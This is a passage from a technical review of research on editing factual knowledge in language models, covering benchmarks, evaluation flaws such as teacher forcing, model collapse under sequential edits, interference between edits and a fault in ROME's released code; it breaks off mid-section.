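Because there is no documented product to observe, the best evidence of how edits hold up in use comes from experiments that test a model beyond the prompt used for the edit. The first doubts came from people who tried ROME by hand in 2022. After an edit changed Jeff Bezos's native language to French, the model answered French whenever a prompt contained his name, but Spanish when the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon". After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower".

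A few hand-picked prompts on small models can't show how common such failures are. In 2023, three research groups built benchmarks that could.

### Edits that leak into the next question

CounterFact's locality prompts are about neighbouring subjects and don't mention the edit. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) suspected that this hides damage, so they made CounterFact+, which puts a statement of the edit before each of these prompts. For example, if an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" in CounterFact. CounterFact+ puts the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." before the same prompt, and the correct answer is still French.

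The table gives the percentage of prompts for which GPT-J found the right answer more likely than the edit's new answer.

| GPT-J after one edit | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 79 | 54 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |

The extra sentence causes errors even in the unedited model, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words from the preceding text. Edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same test. On CounterFact+, ROME lowers the score by 30 points and MEMIT by 23, while capped fine-tuning lowers it by only 9. On the original test, none of the three lowers the score by more than 4 points.

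Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the problem "loud facts". After they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, merely mentioning the Louvre led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome. In a chat, earlier questions and answers stay in the prompt, so a user who asks about an edited subject and then about a similar one creates nearly the same situation. The researchers didn't test conversations, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

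### Facts that follow from the edit

A change to one fact usually implies changes to others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains six kinds of test. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, they are:

- *Logical generalization:* Prince should now be a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe.
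- *Composition through the new answer:* the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- *Composition through another subject:* the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
- *Aliases:* Carminowe should also be a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.
- *Preservation:* Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- *Other relations:* Prince's mother should stay the same.

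The scoring favours the editing methods. Cohen and colleagues left out edits that failed on their own prompt and kept only test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND was only 38% to 66%.

Aliases caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. Many aliases probably share words with the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Bezos example, where "the founder of Amazon" shares no words with "Jeff Bezos". Logical generalization was much harder, especially for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% on popular ones. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to spread edits using logical rules, still calls logical generalization the most challenging category.

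When an edit failed to carry over to a related fact, the model often gave neither the old answer nor the new one. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on Llama and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. Leaving Llama unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better than any weight edit, with accuracy 29 points higher than ROME's.

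In *MQuAKE*, the third benchmark, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked questions that chain two to four facts, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The answer to that question has to change when Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson. They used only chains in which GPT-J knew every original fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if at least one of the three answers was right.

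| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly, which shows roughly how well it can chain facts. After ROME edits, it gave the new answer to only 7.4% of questions, even though it recalled most of the edited facts when asked directly. When Zhong and colleagues prompted the edited model to write out its steps, its score rose to about half the unedited model's score.

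ROME's mechanism suggests an explanation. The edit takes effect when the subject's name passes through the edited layer. A question about the founder of Amazon doesn't contain the name Jeff Bezos, and the model may not identify him until after that layer. If the model first writes "The founder of Amazon is Jeff Bezos", the name is in the text and can trigger the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) could test this explanation because it separates 240 two-step questions that need the edited fact in the first step from 359 that need it in the second.

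Zhong and colleagues' solution, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged. The model splits a question into smaller ones and checks each tentative answer against a stored list of edits. MeLLo beat the weight-editing methods by a large margin, which is consistent with the RippleEdits result. So by mid-2023 there were good reasons to keep new facts outside the model if users would need to reason with them.

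### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

Locate-and-edit methods assume that finding where a model stores a fact shows which weights to change. The ROME team supported this assumption by comparing averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested it for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. It ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. If tracing identified the right layers, an edit should work best where tracing found a strong effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing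 results raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% may be less impressive than it sounds, because ROME's success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The last layer therefore probably accounts for much of the variation, and scores this high leave little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second dataset. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already knew. Across all these comparisons, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, on a task designed to resemble tracing.

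The study undermines the use of causal tracing results to choose which layer to edit. It doesn't dispute that ROME's edits work, or that middle-layer MLPs help the model recall facts at the subject's last token. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of that token. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that information about a subject builds up across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

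Toolkit users therefore lose little by accepting EasyEdit's default layer instead of tracing each fact. It is still unclear which default is best. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), which recommends gradient analysis, measures success with EasyEdit's teacher-forced scores, so the layers it identifies as better might not produce better answers in ordinary use.

### The Mirage study

The 2023 benchmarks mostly tested whether an edit affects the right related facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, ACL 2025) found that an edited model often fails to give a usable answer even to the question the edit was supposed to fix. The team came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the search company Baidu.

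Yang and colleagues' benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. One example is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (answer: "Horacio Coppola"). GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase of the question. Yang and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, one at a time, always starting from the unedited model. They ran all six methods in EasyEdit. For ROME, they used a corrected version, R-ROME, because the usual code computed keys inconsistently.

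The table compares the percentage of edits that passed the field's usual test with the percentage that passed a test modelled on ordinary question answering. WISE stores edits in a separate memory and sends each question to either that memory or the original one.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat, usual test | Llama-2-7B-chat, realistic test | Mistral-7B, realistic test | Llama-3-8B, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
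| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| ROME (corrected) | 95.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 54.4 | – |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On Llama 2, the average fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. Harder questions explain only a small part of this drop, because the same change of test also lowered scores on the older datasets. Averaged over methods and models, reliability fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

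The 38.5% is an average over methods that performed very differently. FT-M, ROME and MEMIT each corrected more than half of the wrong answers, while WISE and GRACE, both newer than ROME and MEMIT, did far worse. This gap did not show on the usual test, where all six methods scored above 90%. On CounterFact, ROME still scored between 83.6% and 87.7% on the realistic test.

FT-M, the fine-tuning baseline that EasyEdit's developers added in 2024, roughly matched ROME and MEMIT. On Llama 2 it did better with reworded questions, answering 56.0% correctly, compared with 41.1% for ROME and 45.0% for MEMIT. But on Llama 3 it changed many more unrelated answers than ROME did, with a locality of 61.0% compared with 92.0%. Whether FT-M or ROME is better therefore depends on the model and on how important it is to keep unrelated answers unchanged.

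### Four differences in testing

The two tests differ in four ways:

1. *Prompt.* The usual test repeats the bare question used for the edit. The realistic test puts an instruction in front, such as "Please answer the question".
2. *Generation.* The usual test uses teacher forcing. In the realistic test, the model continues from its own words, as it would in any real use.
3. *Length.* In the usual test, the output ends after as many tokens as the right answer has. In the realistic one, the model writes until it produces a stopping mark, such as a full stop or a new line.
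4. *Scoring.* The usual score is the share of tokens that match the right answer. In the realistic test, another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges the whole answer as right or wrong.

The Grete Stern question shows how teacher forcing works. Suppose the correct answer, "Horacio Coppola", is two tokens, one for each name, and the edited model first predicts "Juan". In normal use, the model would continue from "Juan" and perhaps write "Juan Pérez", with both names wrong. Under teacher forcing, the tester marks "Juan" as an error but then gives the model "Horacio" and has it predict the next token, which may well be "Coppola". One of the two tokens is then right, so the edit scores 50%, although a user would have seen neither correct name.

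Teacher forcing inflates scores by giving credit for the later parts of answers that started badly. It also sets the length of the answer, so the model isn't tested on where it stops. But it can't give a partly wrong answer a perfect score, because if the model's top prediction is right at every position, the model would also write those tokens by itself, given the same prompt.

Yang and colleagues measured the four differences on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Their separate comparisons form one sequence, in which each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

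| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Let the model use its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The last change, letting the model keep writing, lowers scores the most for every method except GRACE. In the published abstract, Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but they count the leaked length as part of it. If teacher forcing means only that the model receives the right tokens, removing it lowers ROME's score by about 8 points, while the last change lowers it by almost 23.

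The failures at the end of an answer vary in seriousness. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer is wrong, though a reader would still learn the name and a programmer could remove the repetition. Another model got the date of April Fools' Day right but then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd", an error that no simple filter would catch. With ROME, stopping the model in exactly the right place could raise the score in this experiment from 56% to about 78%.

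GRACE failed for a different reason. Adding a short instruction usually broke the match with the stored edit, even though the question hadn't changed.

### One edit after another

A product that needs corrections will keep needing them, so Yang and colleagues also tested 1,000 edits made in sequence. On the realistic test, each of the three models answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly after editing with ROME, and at most 0.2% after editing with MEMIT. With FT-M, the average was 40.5%. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the methods other than FT-M, but the scores in their table give that figure only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 3%.

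FT-M scored 40.5% but changed most unrelated answers. Only 7.2% stayed the same on Llama 2, 20.4% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama 3, so the models lost much more than they gained. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but taught the models almost nothing.

Applying edits one at a time is a harsh test for a batch method like MEMIT. A user could instead keep a list of all corrections and apply the whole list to a fresh copy of the model whenever the list grows. This was the best way to use MEMIT, but its score on Llama 3 stayed below 30% even with all 1,000 edits in one batch. Splitting the edits into smaller batches lowered the score much further. In a separate run with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and later batches were also less effective.

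Yang and colleagues tested only methods that change the model or add components to it, and they acknowledge that putting facts into the prompt may work better. The models they edited have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The study is therefore strong evidence against the field's usual test and against using these methods on these models, but it doesn't show that editing must fail.

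### HalluEditBench

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already raised a related objection in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*. Before any edit, Llama-2-7B scored 47.4% on WikiData recent, 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio, so a high score after editing is weak evidence of how many errors an editor has corrected. Some of the initial score may be partial credit for matching tokens, but a test of corrections should start with questions the model gets wrong.

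HalluEditBench tests editing methods on questions that a model answered incorrectly before editing. Huang and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata into questions, collected more than 10,000 wrong answers from each of three models, and sampled about 2,000 per model. One question asks who OpenAI's chief scientist is, and a model might still name Ilya Sutskever instead of Jakub Pachocki. FT-M, which had scored close to 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral.

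On the original questions, the methods generally ranked as follows, from worst to best: FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, a prompt containing the new fact, and GRACE. GRACE came last in the Mirage study, probably because of how the prompts were worded, since it can do very well when the test repeats the edited question exactly. Other HalluEditBench results support this explanation. When Huang and colleagues reworded the question, reversed it, or turned it into a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, GRACE did worse than the unedited model. Only the prompt-based method improved clearly on these questions.

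Huang and colleagues test locality with questions about the edited subject itself. After changing the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for instance, they ask who its chief executive is. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the prompt-based one left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. On QAEdit, where the locality questions are unrelated to the edited subject, single ROME edits preserved more than 90% of the answers. This contrast fits ROME's low locality on KnowEdit.

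ROME and MEMIT did have one advantage over a prompt. Huang and colleagues told the edited models up to ten times that their new answer was wrong. Llama 3 and Mistral mostly kept the answer when edited with ROME or MEMIT, but easily dropped it when edited with GRACE or the prompt-based method. Llama 2 dropped it with every method. An edit in the weights might therefore be worth some of its drawbacks for a chatbot whose sceptical users dispute its answers.

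### Tests in 2026

Newer papers have taken up parts of this criticism. The clearest response so far from people who develop editing methods is *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a method of its own. It accepts the main point, that teacher forcing makes edits look more usable than they are. It reports the usual scores but adds a test in which the model writes its own answer, along with multiple-choice and multi-step questions.

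*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also scores generated text instead of comparing probabilities. But the model generates only as many tokens as the longer of the old and new answers, and the edit counts as a success if the new answer appears among them. The model must produce the answer without help, but it has no room to ruin a right answer by continuing, which was the largest source of failure for ROME in the Mirage study. An edited model could therefore score high on this test and still do poorly in a chat.

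*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tests whether an edit survives contradiction, using two prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. The stronger prompt restates the old fact and adds a made-up apology, as if the model had already conceded. This is a harder test than Huang and colleagues' simple objections, and closer to what a persistent user might do.

Other developers still use the old test. *KLOD*, published in August 2026, follows what it calls EasyEdit's traditional teacher-forcing protocol and counts matching tokens, although EasyEdit has since added a stricter option. Using the old protocol makes a new method easier to compare with earlier ones. But a practitioner choosing between methods would learn little from those scores, since GRACE reached 98.3% on the same kind of test and later got 1.2% on the same questions.

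## Controlled tests of damage to the rest of the model

An edit that damages the model can spoil answers that used to be right, including some the user would never think to check, whereas an edit that simply fails leaves a wrong answer uncorrected. Researchers usually check for such damage by measuring locality, and single ROME edits tend to do well on it. In the Mirage study, for example, these edits preserved more than 90% of unrelated answers on QAEdit.

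A locality test samples a few factual questions, but ROME changes a matrix that processes every token of every input, including arithmetic problems, documents to summarize and casual conversation. An edited model can therefore keep its answers to the sampled questions while losing many of its other abilities.

### What a locality score can miss

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), several of whom later wrote the Mirage study, compare two edits to GPT-2 XL that show how misleading locality can be. Besides locality, they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. They also used PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%.

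| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 68 | 70.8 |
| Maker of the product Motion: Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6 |
| Home of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8 |

The first edit broke the model even though it passed the locality test, while the second failed the test but did no other visible harm. The consistency score from the ROME paper was no more reliable, with the broken model scoring 69 and the healthy one 44.

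Averages hide the problem too. If one edit in several hundred destroys a model, the mean locality over thousands of edits hardly moves.

### Damage from one edit

After Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text. To find out how common this was, they used EasyEdit to run ROME, MEMIT, MEND and capped fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, then measured perplexity on 50 sentences from books, Wikipedia and the web. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

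With ROME, 77 single edits from CounterFact each collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2. If the team tried all 21,919 records, the rates were about one edit in 280, one in 260 and one in 1,040, respectively. The most damaged edited copy of GPT-J scored 51.9% on PIQA, down from 75.4%, and zero on LAMBADA, down from 61.4%. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

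In the two GPT models, the subject of a dangerous edit was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama 2, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." Researchers later traced collapses of this kind to a coding fault.

Correcting facts about famous companies or countries would have been riskier than the CounterFact rates suggest. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false statements about well-known one-word subjects, and 469 of them, about a third, collapsed GPT-2 XL when inserted with ROME.

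Running full benchmarks after every edit would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues propose using perplexity as a warning sign. They produced 23 damaged versions of each model, with perplexities from near the original level to about 50,000, and found that scores on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose. The check takes little computation and reliably catches a collapse, but the threshold of 1,000 is too high to catch lesser damage. After 107 single MEMIT edits to ordinary facts, Llama 2 had a perplexity of only about 100, yet its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, had dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%. Comparing each edited model's perplexity with its value before editing would be safer.

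### Damage from a sequence of edits

That MEMIT result comes from a second experiment, in which Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in a row without restoring the model between edits. They did this with two sets of edits, one that had caused collapses with ROME and one chosen randomly from ordinary edits. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Edits | Method | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
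|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| Ordinary | Capped fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | ROME | 38 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary | MEMIT | 100 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard | ROME | over 100 billion | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard | MEMIT | 68,500 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

ROME did surprisingly well on ordinary edits, and much better than fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues write that both ROME and MEMIT preserved the model's capabilities on these edits, but their figures don't support that for MEMIT. On the hard edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded, so it had changed little in the model.

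Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic about ROME. They used EasyEdit to insert facts from zsRE into GPT-2 XL, Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B, then tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as ROME edits accumulated. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Gu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and often required an exact format, such as "yes" or "no", so a small change in how a model phrased its answers could lower its score by many points.

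The sharpest drop Gu and colleagues reported, to nearly zero on every task after one edit, came from KN, an older method that changes individual neurons, and not from ROME. They may also have missed ROME's single-edit failures because they used zsRE. Yang and colleagues found no collapses when they used ROME to insert zsRE facts into GPT-J.

Gu and colleagues blame the damage on excessive changes to the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. They call the result overfitting to the edited facts, though these figures measure only how much the weights changed.

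In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) give the most detailed record of a model's decline. They ran the original code on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits in which no subject appeared twice. During editing, they tested whether the newest edit had worked, how many earlier edits survived, and how well the model did on four language tasks.

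With ROME, the model declined in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and some of its ability on the language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused it to lose almost all earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked.

Gupta and colleagues call the edits that trigger the sudden phase disabling edits. A disabling edit did the same harm when they applied it first, to an unedited model. Disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. They are probably the same kind of edit that Yang and colleagues found, and the timing is consistent with this. If one CounterFact edit in 260 breaks GPT-J, a random sequence will reach its first after 260 edits on average, and quite often before 100 or after 500. The sudden phase therefore seems to depend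 mostly on when a sequence happens to include one of these facts, not on a limit to how many edits a model can hold.

The gradual phase is harder to dismiss, because models in the Mirage study still got almost every edited question wrong after 1,000 edits with a corrected version of ROME.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When Gupta and colleagues used it to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time, the sudden phase began only after about 1,400. MEMIT also lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and the edits that broke the model late in a sequence did not break it when they were made first. GPT-J kept its scores on the language tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. Llama 2 lost most of its score on Natural Questions after 107 edits. The number of edits that can safely be made with MEMIT therefore depends on the model and on what the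 user needs it to do.

### Damage from a batch

Gu and colleagues tested MEMIT and MEND on batches of edits, the case that suits MEMIT best and one that Gupta and colleagues didn't test. In most cases a single batch lowered scores on the eight tasks, and larger batches generally did more harm. Applying several batches in a row led to similar declines.

These results don't establish how large a batch of edits must be to seriously damage the model. The batch of 10,000 edits in the MEMIT paper did only mild damage to neighbouring facts, but the paper includes no general tests of reasoning or comprehension, so it doesn't show whether the edits harmed those abilities more.

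### Edits that contradict each other

An edited model can remain fluent and still contain inconsistent facts. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Several of the researchers also developed EasyEdit, and they published these warnings within months of its release.

They call the first problem knowledge conflict. Suppose one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should now assign a higher probability to Jacques being Maurice's husband than to his being Marie's. After two ROME edits of this kind, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J never did. MEMIT succeeded in 2% of cases on GPT-2 XL and none on GPT-J, while fine-tuning and MEND succeeded in 4% to 15%. When both edits named the same subject, though, ROME replaced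 the older fact over 99% of the time.

A ROME request edits a fact in only one direction, so the second edit changes the model's output about Jacques but leaves the statement about Marie in place. A user could add another edit for Marie, but would first have to notice the contradiction.

A second test edits two facts that are linked by a third. For example, one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and another changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Neither edit should change the fact that *Hamlet* is a notable work by Shakespeare. ROME lowered the probability of such linking facts by 70% on GPT-2 XL and 81% on GPT-J, and MEMIT lowered it by 25% and 65%. Fine-tuning lowered it most, by about 90%.

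Li and colleagues call the other problem knowledge distortion. They changed a fact and then used a second edit to change it back. In their example, the question of where Joe Biden was born has two acceptable answers, Scranton and America, and the model was much less able to give them after the two edits. Their remedy is to name all the correct answers in the second edit.

A second ROME edit would exactly undo the first if it used the same key and the old value vector, because the two changes to the matrix would cancel. But ROME searches for a new vector that produces the requested answer, and this vector may not contain everything the old one did. Keeping a copy of the original weights, as EasyEdit's restore switch does, is therefore a safer way to reverse an edit than trying to edit the model back.

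### How one edit disturbs another

Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, a paper from the AAAI 2025 conference, offer a mathematical account of the gradual decline. They start from ROME's formula and add up its effects over a sequence. Let kᵢ be the key of edit i, and let δᵢ be the change that this edit makes to the output for its own key. After n edits, the output for some other key k has moved by:

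p(k₁, k)δ₁ + p(k₂, k)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k)δₙ, where p(kᵢ, k) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀk / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ

This sum is the interference term. The coefficient p measures how much two keys overlap. If it is zero, the edit does not change the other fact, and if it is one, the other fact receives the whole change. Every edit adds to the sum for knowledge the model had from the start, but only later edits add to it for an edited fact, so the oldest edits are damaged most.

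In the earlier two-dimensional example, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and a first edit made the key (1, 1) return (2, 1). A second edit now has to add (0, 1) to the output for its own key.

- *Orthogonal keys.* Let the second key be (4, −1). Then C⁻¹k₂ is (1, −1), and its dot product with (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0. The coefficient is zero, and the first edit still returns (2, 1).
- *Overlapping keys.* Let the second key be (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k₂ is (0.5, 1). Its dot product with (1, 1) is 1.5 and with (2, 1) is 2, so the coefficient is 0.75. The first edit receives three quarters of the change and now returns (2, 1.75).

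The keys (1, 1) and (4, −1) are at right angles only after whitening, a rescaling by C that makes all directions equally common. Hu and colleagues found that angles between keys in Llama 3 cluster around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

A matrix can hold only a limited number of orthogonal keys, and a model stores far more facts than that. Hu and colleagues computed the overlaps among 128 facts in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. In every layer of every model, most overlaps were close to zero, but some were large. Larger models tended to have less overlap, which suggests they might tolerate more edits.

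In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky have an overlap coefficient of 1.00, so an edit there that makes French the native language of one does the same to the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reach 1.00. These overlaps may arise because ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, which carries little information from the earlier words at the first layer, and the names in each pair end in the same letters or digits. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the facts in such pairs are closely related. ROME normally edits later layers, where the two men may be easier to distinguish.

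The interference account explains several earlier results. Questions about the edited subject use nearly the same key as the edit, so the edit affects them almost in full. That fits ROME's low locality on KnowEdit and the damage to facts that link *Hamlet* and Shakespeare. The account also explains why batch edits do less damage, since MEMIT solves for all the keys in a batch together.

Hu and colleagues go further and call overlap the fundamental reason why long sequences of edits fail. Overlap must mathematically cause some interference, but they mainly measured unedited models, so their results don't show how much of an actual collapse it causes. They also expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits. That would be right if all the contributions pointed the same way, but they report overlaps that average zero, so many should cancel. The combined interference from a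 hundred edits with overlaps of 0.1 would be ten times the size of a typical edit in the worst case, but only about the size of one edit if the signs were random.

### A dispute over how to measure locality

Locality scores may fail to detect a collapsed model, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that they are also poor at ranking methods that cause milder damage. The usual scores compare an edited model's answers with the dataset's official answers, whether or not the model gave those answers before it was edited. In a test on 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, the answers of an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the official ones only 33% of the time.

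The standard zsRE score barely distinguishes questions a model can answer from questions it can't, because teacher forcing gives credit for predictable later tokens. The unedited model got 40.6% of tokens right on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it couldn't.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. Their simplest measure is how often the most likely next token after a prompt stays the same. They also compare the five or ten most likely tokens and the full probability distributions.

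To see which scores reflect real differences, the researchers inserted 2,000 facts into Llama 3 in one MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight on old keys, from 150 to 1.5 million. On CounterFact, the old score stayed between 87% and 90%, while agreement on the top token ranged from 74% to 95%. They then compared ten editing methods, five of which are listed here with their old and new scores.

| Llama-3-8B, 2,000 edits in a batch | CounterFact, old score | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, old score | zsRE, same top token |
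|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| RECT | 87.9 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| EMMET | 87.3 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |

Several earlier conclusions now look weaker. In the MEMIT paper, locality on zsRE barely changed after 10,000 edits, which seemed to show that the edits did almost no harm, but that score might have stayed level even if they had done harm. PMET's narrow lead over MEMIT on CounterFact is also hard to defend, since PMET changes the model's other outputs far more. AlphaEdit matches MEMIT on the old scores but not on the new ones. The finding that EMMET and MEMIT do similar damage still holds, as do the results of Yang et al., Gupta et al. and Gu et al. on general tasks, which don't depend on locality scores.

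The new measure also ranks methods more consistently across the two datasets. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.10 with the old scores and 0.82 with the new ones. The pattern also appears outside Llama 3. After the same number of MEMIT edits at the usual setting, Qwen2.5-7B's top token stayed the same on 61% of CounterFact prompts but only 13% of zsRE prompts. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the newest models, whose training data may have included the test questions.

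However, a different top token doesn't always mean lost knowledge. An unedited chat model might open its answer with "The", while a model edited with 2,000 short answers might start directly with the name. This probably happened on zsRE, because exact matches with the official answers rose from 0.2% to 5.1% after MEMIT's edits, even though the edits had not taught the model those answers. The 46% on zsRE therefore likely overstates how much MEMIT made the model forget, although the changes would still be a problem for a user who wanted everything else to stay the same.

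## Code audits: faults that passed from the original release into later tools

Some single ROME edits ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because the code released with the ROME paper computes something slightly different from the paper's formula, which is sound. Two research groups discovered this independently in 2024, two years after the release. By then, EasyEdit and a good deal of published research relied on that code.

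In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) looked for the cause of disabling edits, which make a model collapse immediately. They made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found a cluster that changed the weights far more than the rest. Nothing in ROME's mathematics explained the cluster, so they compared the formula with the code.

### Two keys in place of one

ROME's key is an average over copies of the prompt with different random prefixes. Call this averaged key k̄, and let k° be the key that the model computes from the prompt alone. The formula uses k̄ throughout, but the released code uses both:

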